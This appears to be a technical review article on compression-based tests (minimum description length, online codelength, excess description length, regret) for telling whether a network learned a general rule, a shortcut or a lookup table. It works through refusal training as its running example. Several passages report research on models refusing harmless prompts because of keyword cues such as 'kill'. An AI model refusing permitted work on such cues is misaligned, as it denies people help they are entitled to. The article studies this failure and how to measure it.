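# Compression-based tests of whether a model learned a rule or memorized its training examples

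## Rules, lookup tables and code lengths

Compression-based tests of learning use bit counts to judge whether a machine-learning model learned a rule or memorized its training examples. They rest on the observation that a rule that gives the right answer in many cases is usually much shorter to write down than a table with one answer per case. A short description of a model's behaviour is therefore some evidence that the model picked up a regularity and did not merely store its examples. The idea comes from information theory and statistics of the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers have since turned it into several measurements on neural networks.

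The tests matter to AI safety because a model's behavior on its training examples is not enough to show what it learned. Developers give language models safety training, which is further training meant to make them refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as intended. Suppose a model then refuses every harmful prompt in its training set and answers every harmless one. At least three accounts of what the model learned fit this record, and only one of them supports the conclusion the developer wants to draw, that the model will refuse harmful prompts in general.

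### The intended rule, the lookup and the shortcut

The model may have learned the intended rule, which is the general rule that the designers of the training data had in mind. It may instead have learned a lookup, which reproduces the trained answers case by case and doesn't help with new cases. Or it may have learned a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data and extends to new cases but is not the intended one. For example, a model that refuses whenever a prompt contains the word "kill" would score well on many collections of harmful prompts, but it would also refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen process.

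*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The simple network they trained went by location. Testing it on new images made the same way could not reveal this, because all three rules give the same answers on them. When the shapes appeared in unfamiliar places, the network could only guess.

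A fresh test set from the same source as the training set will therefore reveal a lookup table, which has no entry for a new image, but not a shortcut. To detect the shortcut, a tester needs data on which the candidate rules give different answers, and so needs to have thought of the shortcut beforehand.

What a model learns can fall anywhere between a lookup table and a fully general rule, so a test that returns only "rule" or "lookup" will misdescribe many models. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses the term local generalization for competence on new cases from a familiar distribution that the training examples cover densely. A model with only local generalization is correct near its trained cases and unreliable elsewhere. For example, it might refuse a slightly reworded version of a request it was trained to refuse, but comply when the same request is made in another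 language or split across a long conversation.

Keyword shortcuts turn up in safety training, and an experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) produced some on purpose. The researchers trained models on responses to 256 harmful queries. Most responses gave only a rationale, but about 51 in each version also had an explicit refusal statement, added wherever the query contained that version's chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). They then tested the models on 250 harmless queries that looked harmful, fifty for each word. Compliance fell on queries containing the word paired with refusal and hardly changed on the rest.

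This can happen without anyone rigging the data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examined the wording left in harmful training samples after the openly harmful phrases are removed. In the model's internal representations, harmless queries that the model rejected were closer to this leftover wording than harmless queries that it accepted. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that appending an irrelevant harm-related word to a benign prompt can make a model refuse it. All of this evidence concerns needless refusals, and a model may well be sensitive to such words while also having some grasp of the intended rule. Still, a model that relies on these cues may also make the worse mistake of complying with a harmful prompt that lacks them.

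### What perfect training accuracy leaves open

Networks can memorize their training examples under ordinary training, so a perfect score on the training set does not by itself indicate that a network learned a rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary image networks without changing the training settings. One network, with about 1.65 million adjustable weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on test images, which is chance. With the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100% in training, and it scored 85.75% on test images. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

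So the training score was the same for a network that generalized and for one that could only have memorized. The researchers also randomized only a share of the labels. Whatever the share, the networks again fitted the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily as the share grew. The researchers plausibly infer that the networks used whatever signal remained and memorized the rest. A single network can contain both a rule and a lookup table, and for a safety-trained model the useful question may be how much of its behaviour comes from each.

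Ten years later, the finding still stands, but its explanation remains open. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the whole class of models available to the learner is simple, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels. This guarantee does not cover networks that fit random labels. On many newer accounts, training favours simple solutions among the many that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization, so these accounts appeal to simplicity without the kind of proof that classical theory provides. Their objection also applies to the tests in this report, which use a short description as evidence of how a model will behave on new cases.

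The random-label experiment suggests one possible measure, which is how much information a network has to absorb from its training labels. This amount differed greatly between the two networks, although they had the same architecture and the same training score. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the random labels for the 50,000 training images carried about 166,000 bits, with no pattern to shorten them. The true labels depend on what the photographs show, so a network that has learned this dependence does not need to store them one at a time.

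### From probabilities to codelengths

Information theorists make this precise with a sender and a receiver. Both have the inputs (here, the prompts), but only the sender has the labels (here, "refuse" or "comply"). The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and the number of bits needed is the codelength of the labels.

If the two parties know nothing further, each label takes one bit. If they share a model that assigns probabilities to the labels, they can give short codewords to probable labels and long codewords to improbable ones. A label with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.03 bits at 0.98, and about 5.64 bits at 0.02.

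The logarithm arises because there are few short codewords. The receiver has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. The codelengths *L* must therefore satisfy the Kraft inequality: the sum of 2^(−*L*) over all possible messages is at most 1. For example, at most two messages can have one-bit codewords, and at most four can have two-bit codewords. Since probabilities also sum to 1, each 2^(−*L*) can be treated as the probability of a message, which makes *L* the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* treats codelengths and probabilities as two descriptions of the same thing. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but over a long sequence of labels the rounding adds at most one bit in total.

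For a set of *n* labels *y* with inputs *x*, the cost under a shared model is

L = −log₂ p(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ).

Apart from the unit, this is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimize when they train most classifiers and language models. Training software usually reports the average loss using natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. An average loss of 0.098, for example, is 0.141 bits per label. Developers therefore already have a codelength for every training run, and it is more informative than accuracy. Suppose two models are both wrong on 2% of prompts. If one gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 whenever it is wrong, each of those labels takes about 10 bits to encode. If the other gives it 0.02, each takes 5.64 bits.

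But the network that memorized random labels also had a training loss near zero, so by this measure its labels take almost no bits to encode. The sum counts only the labels and assumes that the receiver already has the trained model.

### Charging for the model

The simplest remedy is the two-part code. The sender first transmits the model, then the labels encoded with its help, and the total is

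L(model) + L(labels given the model).

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the model that makes this total smallest. Jorma Rissanen introduced both the name and the two-part code for statistical models in 1978, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). In curve fitting, for example, a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through any *n* points with different horizontal positions, but it needs *n* coefficients, and sending those saves little over sending the points. A curve of low degree that misses most points slightly can make the total much smaller.

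A large saving in bits is strong evidence that the labels follow some pattern, because a code fixed in advance almost never shortens random labels by much. Grünwald shows by counting codewords that any code chosen before seeing the labels can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−*k*) of all sequences of *n* binary labels by more than *k* bits. For coin-flip labels, the probability of saving more than 20 bits is therefore below one in a million. The code must be chosen first because anyone who already knows the labels can invent a code that gives that particular sequence the codeword "1".

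Applying the two-part code to a neural network is harder than applying it to a polynomial. At 32 bits each, the 1.65 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network take up about 53 million bits, more than three hundred times as many as a list of the random labels. By that count, a table of the labels is shorter than the network, whatever the network has learned. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that networks usually have far shorter descriptions, but someone has to choose the code for the weights, and that choice determines which models count as simple. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the sender must round the weights to some precision, and that the rounding shifts the balance between the two parts. Online coding avoids the problem by never transmitting the weights. Instead, it encodes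 each block of labels using the predictions of a model trained on the earlier blocks, and adds up the bits this takes.

Counting parameters can also understate how much a model can memorize. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(α*x*), which has only one parameter, α, but can match any pattern of binary labels on suitably placed points. The digits of α then encode the lookup table.

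The ideal measure would allow every possible description and take the length of the shortest. This is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given object or, for a rule, computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program prints, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Capping running time and memory makes the search possible, and as Shaw and colleagues describe, the result falls towards the true value as the cap rises.

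Every practical figure is therefore an upper bound, relative to a chosen code. A test can prove that a short description exists by finding one, but a failed search proves very little. Ordinary compression software finds no pattern in the digits of π, for example, though a short program can print any number of them. If a test fails to compress a model's refusals, the refusals may come from a lookup table, or the code may have no short way to express the rule behind them.

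Researchers disagree about how much the choice of code matters. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a hypothesis that is short in one encoding can always be made long in another, so which individual models count as simple depends on the encoding. Grünwald concedes that the crude two-part code has this weakness, but replies that refined versions of MDL use a principle to choose the code. He adds that preferring simple models when data are scarce is a sound strategy even in a complicated world, because it does not assume that simple models are more likely to be true. His reply works well for choosing between families of statistical models, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know what one trained network will do.

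### A worked example with 1,000 labels

If a model should refuse half of 1,000 prompts, a lookup table that lists the answers in order takes 1 bit per prompt, or 1,000 bits in total.

Now suppose that sender and receiver share a vocabulary of 1,024 words, so each word takes 10 bits. The twelve-word rule "refuse if the answer would help someone do serious harm to others" then takes 120 bits to send. If the rule gives the wrong label for 2% of the prompts, the 980 correct labels take about 0.03 bits each, or about 29 in all, and the 20 exceptions take 5.64 bits each, or about 113. The labels therefore take about 141 bits, which brings the total to 120 + 141 = 261. The rule saves 739 bits, far more than chance could plausibly produce.

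The 120-bit figure assumes that the receiver can already apply the words "serious harm" to a prompt. Otherwise the sender would have to spell the concept out, and the rule might take more bits than the whole table. A fair comparison also has to account for the proportion of each label. If nine labels in ten were refusals, a sender who knew only that proportion could transmit all 1,000 labels in 469 bits, so the rule would have to take fewer bits than that.

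With fewer prompts, the lookup table is shorter than the rule. At 100 labels, the lookup table takes 100 bits and the rule takes about 134, of which 120 are fixed regardless of the number of labels. The two lengths are equal when *n* = 120 + 0.141*n*, at about 140 labels.

A shortcut can enter the same contest. Let the sender transmit four words from the shared vocabulary, for 40 bits, on the understanding that the model refuses any prompt containing one of them, and let this rule err on 6% of the prompts. Each label then costs 0.327 bits on average. The totals, in bits, are:

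| Labels | Lookup | Four-word shortcut, 6% errors | Twelve-word rule, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 56 | 127 |
| 100 | 100 | 73 | 134 |
| 300 | 300 | 138 | 162 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 367 | 261 |

The lookup table gives the shortest code up to about 60 labels, the shortcut from there to about 430, and the intended rule beyond that. The ranking changes only because each candidate's fixed code length is spread over more labels. Calling a rule "the shortest description" therefore means little without giving the size of the dataset.

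Code length also seems to predict which feature a trained network relies on, at least in a controlled setting. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below or above five. The colour of the digit also correlated with the label, and in some versions so did a small watermark. For each feature, they estimated the two-part code length of a model that used only that feature, and computed the dataset size at which the feature with the shortest code should change. They then trained networks on datasets of increasing size and recorded which feature each network relied on. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts. Features outside the laboratory are rarely so easy to separate.

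In the versions with a colour shortcut, networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on the shape of the digit, which was the intended feature. In the versions with watermarks, networks given enough data switched from shape to the watermarks, which took many examples to learn but predicted the training labels better. This did harm because the watermarks fail as a guide to the label when the source of the images changes. More data favours whatever predicts best on the training source, and only the makers of the data can ensure that this is the intended rule.

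The refusal example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer collected the harmful prompts by searching for the four listed words, so that the shortcut, like the intended rule, errs on only 2% of the training set. The shortcut's total code length is then 40 + 141 = 181 bits, against 261 for the intended rule. Nine thousand more prompts from the same search would leave the gap at 80 bits. To close it, the developer has to add harmless prompts that contain the listed words and harmful prompts that do not. Once the shortcut errs on 6% of the prompts while the intended rule still errs on 2%, the intended rule gives the shorter code from about 430 labels on.

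## Online codelength: measuring how fast a model learns to predict

Online codelength encodes each block of labels using a network trained only on the earlier blocks, so there is no need to choose a code for the network's weights. A network that learns a general rule soon predicts new labels well, and encoding them takes few bits. Memorized answers don't help predict later labels, so if the network only memorizes, the number of bits per label doesn't fall.

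Online codelength is also called prequential ("predictive sequential") codelength. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who proposed it in 1984.

### The protocol

Before sending anything, the two parties agree on everything that determines the training run except the labels. They share the inputs in a fixed order, the block boundaries, the network architecture, its initial weights, and the training procedure with all its settings. Training also involves chance, for example in how examples are grouped into batches, so they share a random seed, a number from which both computers generate the same "random" choices. They then proceed as follows:

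1. The sender encodes the first block of labels with equal probabilities for all classes. With *K* classes, each label costs log₂ *K* bits.
2. The receiver decodes the block, so both parties now hold the same labelled examples.
3. Each party trains its own copy of the network on these examples. Because everything else is shared, both end up with identical weights.
4. The sender runs the network on the inputs of the next block and encodes each label using the probability that the network gives it. The receiver's copy gives the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the labels.
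5. Both parties add the new block to their training set and return to step 3 until no labels remain.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes this procedure for deep networks. The sender doesn't transmit the weights, because the receiver can rebuild them from the labels by repeating the training. After the last block, both parties can train on the complete dataset and obtain the same final model. In practice, a researcher computes the codelength without transmitting anything, by training the network in stages and adding up its losses on each new block.

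For *n* labels in *S* blocks, let *t*ₛ be the number of labels sent by the end of block *s*, and θₛ the weights after training on those *t*ₛ labels. The online codelength is then

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θₛ),

where *s* runs from 1 to *S* − 1 and *i* runs over the labels in block *s* + 1. If every block holds a single label and the untrained network encodes the first one, this becomes

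L(online) = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θᵢ₋₁).

Each term has the same form as the training loss, but the network that encodes a label has not yet trained on it. Memorizing a label therefore cannot shorten its code, whereas the networks of Zhang and colleagues brought their training loss close to zero by memorizing random labels. The product of the successive predictions is a probability for the whole sequence of labels, and these probabilities sum to 1 over all possible sequences. The predictions therefore define a valid code, and the counting argument against compressing random labels applies to it.

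The sum also has a simple picture. Plot the cost of the next label against the number of labels the network has already trained on, and the online codelength is the area under this learning curve. Blocks turn the curve into a staircase, in which each step is as wide as its block and as high as the block's average cost per label. The area is small when the curve falls early. In this sense, as Marty and colleagues note, a simple model is one that can be learned from few examples. (Regret and excess description length, which come up later, keep only the part of the area above a final level of loss.)

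### A rule learner and a memorizer on 1,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and sends the labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. One network gradually learns a rule, while another only memorizes the labels it has seen and gives "refuse" and "comply" equal probability for any new prompt.

| Block | Labels already trained on | Rule learner, bits per label | Rule learner, bits for the block | Memorizer, bits for the block |
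|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 labels | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 labels | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 200 |
| 600 labels | 400 | 0.05 | 30 | 600 |
| Total | | | 220 | 1,000 |

After a final round of training on all 1,000 labels, both networks answer every training prompt correctly. Their codelengths still differ by 780 bits because the rule learner predicted most of the labels before seeing them. Measuring this difference didn't require anyone to write the rule down or decide how many bits it takes. Almost half of the rule learner's total comes from the first block, when it hadn't learned anything yet.

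A network that learns a shortcut can also have a short online code. The four-word refusal rule from the previous section is wrong on only 2% of the skewed data. If a network learns that rule from the first block, encoding the other 900 labels takes 0.141 bits each, or 127 bits. Adding 100 bits for the first block gives a total of 227 bits, almost the same as the rule learner's. A short online code is therefore good evidence against a pure lookup, but it does not show that the network learned the intended rule.

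Online codelength can distinguish learners that perform equally well at the end of training. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue and labeled each image by its red digit. They compared networks that saw only the red channel, red and green, or all three. With 100,000 training examples, accuracy on held-out images did not clearly favor any of them, but the red-only network's online code was shorter by about 300 nats (430 bits). Most of this difference arose in the first 2,000 or so examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

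### Blier and Ollivier's results

In 2018 it was unclear whether deep networks compressed their training labels at all once the model was paid for. Blier and Ollivier tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They compared several ways of paying for the model, with these results in thousands of bits:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
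| Equal probabilities, no model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22 to 24 | 89.0 |
| Online code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The figures for the two weight codes leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the true totals are higher still. The online code used about 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 for a uniform guess among ten classes. The networks used for these codes also classified test images with 99.5% and 93.3% accuracy, respectively. Their millions of parameters evidently did not prevent them from compressing the labels.

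The large gap between the online and variational codes was unexpected. A variational code describes each weight by a probability distribution, whose spread sets how precisely the sender has to specify the weight. Training minimizes the codelength directly, so one would expect it to be short. Classical theory also gave no reason to expect a gap, because for well-behaved models with *d* parameters, online, two-part and Bayesian codes all use about (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits beyond the unavoidable noise in the labels. Deep networks, however, don't satisfy the assumptions behind that result.

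Blier and Ollivier suggest several possible causes. The optimizer may have missed the best distribution over the weights, or independent bell curves, one per weight, may be too crude to describe a network's good settings. Even an exact Bayesian code, which nobody can compute for such networks, might be longer than the online code. They got similar results with several prior distributions, so they doubt that the prior is the cause, but they leave the question open. The online code needs only good predictions at each stage, which ordinary training is already designed to produce.

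### Estimating the code at lower cost

The label-by-label formula, taken literally, requires a new training run for every label. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, one pass over each training set would process about 1.25 billion images in total. Blier and Ollivier retrained only after 10, 20, 40 labels and so on, doubling up to 40,960. Those training sets contain about 82,000 images in total, less than twice the size of the full dataset.

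Bornschein and colleagues looked for the shortest code achievable with a given amount of computation. They compared retraining from scratch at each block boundary with two ways of continuing from the existing weights. One continued training on all the data so far whenever a new block arrived. The other trained on new examples in small batches while repeatedly mixing in old ones, a technique called replay. They ran up to 250 experiments per method with randomly chosen settings. Small batches with replay gave the shortest codes over most of the range of computation. Their best code for CIFAR-10 took 22,100 nats, or about 31,900 bits, compared with the 45,300 bits that Blier and Ollivier had first reported.

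Replay matters because a network that trains only on the newest data tends to forget what it learned before. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) defines this forgetting as the increase in the codelength of old data after further training. Retraining on all the data seen so far prevents it, but each round then takes longer than the last.

Current work uses both block-based estimates and estimates from a single pass through the data. Yang and colleagues divide the training set into 40 blocks of geometrically growing size and start each round from the previous round's weights, which let them measure 540 networks on CIFAR-10. Marty and colleagues retrain from scratch at every dataset size, averaging ten runs for sizes up to 500 examples and three runs for larger sizes. They describe the computation required as extreme, so they used only small images and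 networks with two hidden layers.

The single-pass estimate requires almost no extra computation, because the training software already computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights. The sum of these losses over all examples in the first pass through the data is an online codelength with one block per batch. Donoway and colleagues define their measure this way, so researchers can calculate it from ordinary training logs and a test score. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a study of synthetic training data generated by programs, uses the same idea to compare data sources. For each program, the researchers trained a fresh network with 0.69 million weights on 40,000 newly generated sequences, using each sequence once and recording the loss before every update.

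The single-pass estimate is rougher as a measure of the information in the model alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends it for crude comparisons, particularly when a loss curve already exists, and recommends requential coding for more accurate figures. Requential coding encodes a model directly by training it on synthetic data drawn from a second, "teacher" model. In the paper's tests, the two methods usually ranked datasets in a similar order, although the single-pass estimate was typically several times larger. Requential coding was two to ten times slower.

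### What moves the number

The same labels can give quite different codelengths depending on how the researcher trains the model. Bornschein and colleagues tested three refinements to training for one type of network on CIFAR-10, and found that the codelength was about 46,700 bits without them and 33,600 with all three. Most of the saving came from a technique that standardizes the network's weights. The regularity in the labels did not change, so comparing the codelengths of two datasets or two models means little unless the training procedure is the same for both.

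Overconfidence on small blocks is a common cause of inflated codes. The memorizer in the example used 1 bit per label because it gave each answer a probability of 0.5. If it had put a probability of 0.99 on one answer and been right half the time, it would have used 0.01 bits for each hit and 6.64 for each miss, or about 3.3 per label on average. Its total would have been nearly 3,100 bits, three times the length of a plain list. Real networks are also overconfident after training on very few examples. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, their best CIFAR-10 network predicted new labels better than a blind guess after about 1,000 examples, but its total codelength didn't fall below that of blind guessing until about 5,000. Letting the sender specify the best of several networks for each block adds only a few bits, and it reduced the total from 45,300 bits to 34,600. Choosing among versions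 of a single network that had trained for different lengths of time worked almost as well.

Calibration is the more common remedy. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020) shows that tuning the temperature, a single number that scales a network's confidence up or down, on a few held-out examples keeps the loss stable even when the training set is small. Bornschein and colleagues adapt this to online coding by scoring each new batch, then using it to adjust the temperature, and only then training the network on it. Scoring comes first because a temperature already tuned on the batch's labels would leak information about them into the score.

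The codelength also depends on the choice of blocks. If the developer in the example had used a first block of 400 labels and a second of 600, the rule learner's codelength would have been 400 + 30 = 430 bits instead of 220. It would have learned just as fast, but the codelength would not have reflected its progress during the first 400 labels. Smaller blocks follow the learning curve more closely but require more retraining. Most researchers therefore use small blocks at the start, where the curve is steepest, and larger ones later.

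Donoway and colleagues point out that an aggressive learning rate, which moves the weights further with each update, may lower the final test loss but give worse predictions early on, and so a longer code. Lowering the rate towards the end of training, a common practice, is also awkward here because new data keep arriving. Bornschein and colleagues see no obvious way to apply such schedules in this setting.

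Continuing from earlier weights saves computing time but can lengthen the code. Networks first trained on part of the data often generalize less well than networks trained on all of it from scratch, even when the rest of the data comes from the same source. Bornschein and colleagues suspect this effect in their results for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where retraining from scratch gave the shortest codes when the computing budget was very large.

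The order of the data can also make the code misleadingly short or long. Suppose the developer sends all 500 refusals first and then all 500 compliances. A network that updates after every few labels can get a short code by predicting the most recent label, without using the prompts. With larger blocks, the same order can make the code far too long, because a network trained only on refusals will give the first compliances a very low probability. Shuffling removes both problems but leaves some random variation between orderings. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same ordering in every comparison or averaging over several, and reporting the variation, especially for small datasets.

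Near-duplicates are probably the most serious problem for anyone trying to detect a lookup table, though online coding has one advantage here over an ordinary test set. If a photo collection holds three or more copies of every picture, a random test set consists almost entirely of pictures that also appear in training, so a pure memorizer scores nearly perfectly. Bornschein and colleagues note that with online coding, the first copy of each picture still adds to the memorizer's codelength. Later copies add almost nothing, however. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are really 250 requests, each in four near-identical wordings, in random order. A memorizer that recognizes rewordings and trains after every label needs about 250 bits, close to the rule learner's 220. With the four blocks of the example, it needs about 405, because several wordings of one request can fall in the same block before the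 network has trained on any of them. The memorizer reaches both figures without learning a rule about harm. To prevent this, the developer has to remove near-duplicates or keep all wordings of a request in the same block.

### What the test needs from the developer

Online codelength is a property of a training procedure and its data, so it can't be calculated from a finished model alone. An outside auditor who receives only the weights of a safety-trained model can measure its loss on the training prompts if the developer supplies them, but that loss is close to zero whether the model learned a rule or memorized the examples. To calculate the online codelength, the auditor needs either the data and the means to repeat the training, or logs from the original run that record the loss on each batch when the model first sees it, before it learns from it. Losses from later passes can't be used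 because the model has already trained on those examples.

A codelength from a rerun measures something slightly different from one computed from training logs. Rerunning training in blocks produces a series of new networks, and with a different seed or schedule these may learn a different rule from the released model. Logs do come from the released model's own training, but a first-pass codelength doesn't reflect any later training. If the developer trained for ten more passes and the model memorized its hardest cases during them, the codelength would be the same.

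The method also needs fixed labels to transmit. Supervised fine-tuning provides them, because the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives scores for them, so there are no fixed labels to encode. Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning and say that reinforcement learning and training on human preferences need further theory. Developers use both in safety training, so even full access to the logs may not be enough to calculate an online codelength for all of a model's safety training.

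## Separating what generalizes from what is stored

Some of the bits in an online codelength encode labels that the network could not predict yet but would have predicted after more training. The rest encode labels that no training could make predictable, for example because the labelers made random mistakes. Suppose they flipped 10% of 1,000 refusal labels at random. Encoding these labels with a network that already has the right rule and error rate still takes 0.469 bits per label, or 469 bits in all. Now suppose the labels are clean, and a network predicts at chance for 469 labels, then learns the rule and predicts the rest perfectly. Its codelength is also 469 bits, although only this second network learned anything from the labels.

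Researchers correct for this by choosing a reference loss, a number of bits per label that they treat as unavoidable, and subtracting it for every label. Three measures differ mainly in that choice. With C for the online codelength and n for the number of labels, they are:

- Surplus description length (SDL), which subtracts the best achievable loss: SDL = C − n × L(best).
- Excess description length (EDL), which subtracts the final network's average loss on a test set from the same source: EDL = C − n × L(test).
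- Regret, which subtracts the final network's average loss on the training labels themselves: regret = C − n × L(train).

On a plot of the learning curve, each measure is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the reference loss. A developer can calculate regret from the training run alone, but needs a test set for EDL. SDL requires the best achievable loss, which is rarely known.

### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

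*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) introduced SDL because rankings of representations by plain codelength can reverse as the dataset grows. Representations here are the different forms in which a small network can receive the same inputs, such as raw pixels or the internal activity of a larger network.

Their theoretical example uses strings of 100 bits. Each label is the parity of the bits at certain fixed positions, meaning whether the number of ones there is odd or even. The two representations are the string itself and a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. The copy is useful immediately, but encoding each label from it always takes 0.469 bits. A learner that sees the strings can treat each label as a linear equation and solve for the positions. It needs one bit for each of about the first 100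 labels and none after that. The copy therefore gives the shorter code for 100 labels, at 47 bits against about 100, but the longer code for 1,000 labels, at 469 bits against about 100.

Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal on real data when they compared three representations of handwritten digits: raw pixels, features from a network trained to reconstruct the digits, and features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. With 60 labelled digits, the reconstruction features gave the shortest code, at 94 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), compared with 123 for the photograph features. With 31,936 digits, the photograph features gave a shorter code than the reconstruction features, at 2,165 nats compared with 4,898. No representation allowed good predictions at 60 digits, so it was too early to rank them.

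To avoid this, they let the researcher set a tolerance, a loss low enough to count as solving the task. SDL then adds up only the loss above the tolerance, over an unlimited supply of labels:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss on new cases after training on i labels and ε is the tolerance. Take the rule learner from the earlier example, whose four blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600 labels cost 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 bits per label. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, its SDL is 90 + 40 + 20 = 150 bits. As long as its loss stays below the tolerance, SDL remains at 150 however many labels follow, whereas the plain codelength keeps growing. If the data run out before the loss reaches the tolerance, SDL is only a lower bound, and the researcher knows that the dataset was too small. With 60 digits, Whitney and colleagues got lower bounds for all three representations.

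The ranking can depend on the tolerance. In the parity example, at a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the faulty copy has an SDL of zero and the strings have an SDL of about 50 bits. At a tolerance of 0.1, the strings have an SDL of about 90 bits and the copy's is infinite, because its loss never falls that low. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the available data and using its validation loss as the tolerance. For safety training, the tolerance has to reflect how many errors the developer can accept. On the skewed refusal data, the four-word shortcut has a loss of 0.141 bits per label, so it would meet a tolerance of 0.15.

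### The generalization gap inside the code

Donoway and colleagues replace the best achievable loss with the loss that the final network actually reaches on a test set. Their EDL can also be written as

EDL = n × (average loss on labels at first sight − final test loss).

EDL is positive if the final network predicts new cases better than its earlier versions did on average during training. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the information the network absorbed from the training labels in a form that helps it predict new cases. Because the test loss is multiplied by n, the number of training labels, small errors in estimating it are magnified. If a small test set makes the estimate off by 0.01 bits, EDL is off by 10 bits for 1,000 labels and by 1,000 bits for 100,000.

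EDL and regret use the same codelength, provided that the researcher computes both from the same run and the same final network. Subtracting one from the other cancels it:

regret − EDL = (C − n × L(train)) − (C − n × L(test)) = n × (L(test) − L(train)).

The difference is the ordinary generalization gap multiplied by the number of labels. The following table illustrates this with the same 1,000 refusal labels. The rule learner ends with a test loss of 0.03 bits and a training loss of 0.01 bits. The memorizer gives both answers equal probability on new prompts. The late learner makes no progress until it trains on all 1,000 labels, when it finds the rule. The shortcut learner uses the four-word rule on the skewed data.

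| Network | Codelength | Training loss | Test loss | EDL | Regret | Regret − EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 220 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 190 | 210 | 20 |
| Late learner | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 970 | 990 | 20 |
| Memorizer | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shortcut learner | 227 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 86 | 86 | 0 |

The last column, which doesn't require a codelength, separates the memorizer from the other three. A developer who only wants to know whether a network stored its answers can compare its training and test losses. The codelength adds information about how much the network learned and how quickly. The rule learner and the late learner end up equally good, but the late learner needs many more labels to get there, and its EDL is five times as large.

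The codelength alone can also mislead. The late learner has the same total as the memorizer because the last block was encoded before the network found the rule. This happens in the parity task with 500-bit strings, because 400 labels are too few to solve the equations and 1,000 are almost certainly enough. The two networks also have nearly the same regret, at 990 against 1,000 bits. Only the test loss, and therefore EDL, shows that one of them learned something general.

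None of these figures counts against the shortcut learner. Its gap is even smaller than the rule learner's because the test prompts are as skewed as the training prompts. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that a high EDL may come from exploiting statistical regularities and does not show how a network makes its predictions.

### Random labels and confident memorizers

Random labels contain nothing to learn, so a measure of general learning should be zero for them. Donoway and colleagues state that the expected EDL is zero in this case and stays near zero however long training continues. This holds for the memorizer in the table, because its predictions on new prompts stay at chance. Its codelength is 1,000 bits, and encoding 1,000 new labels would also take 1,000 bits.

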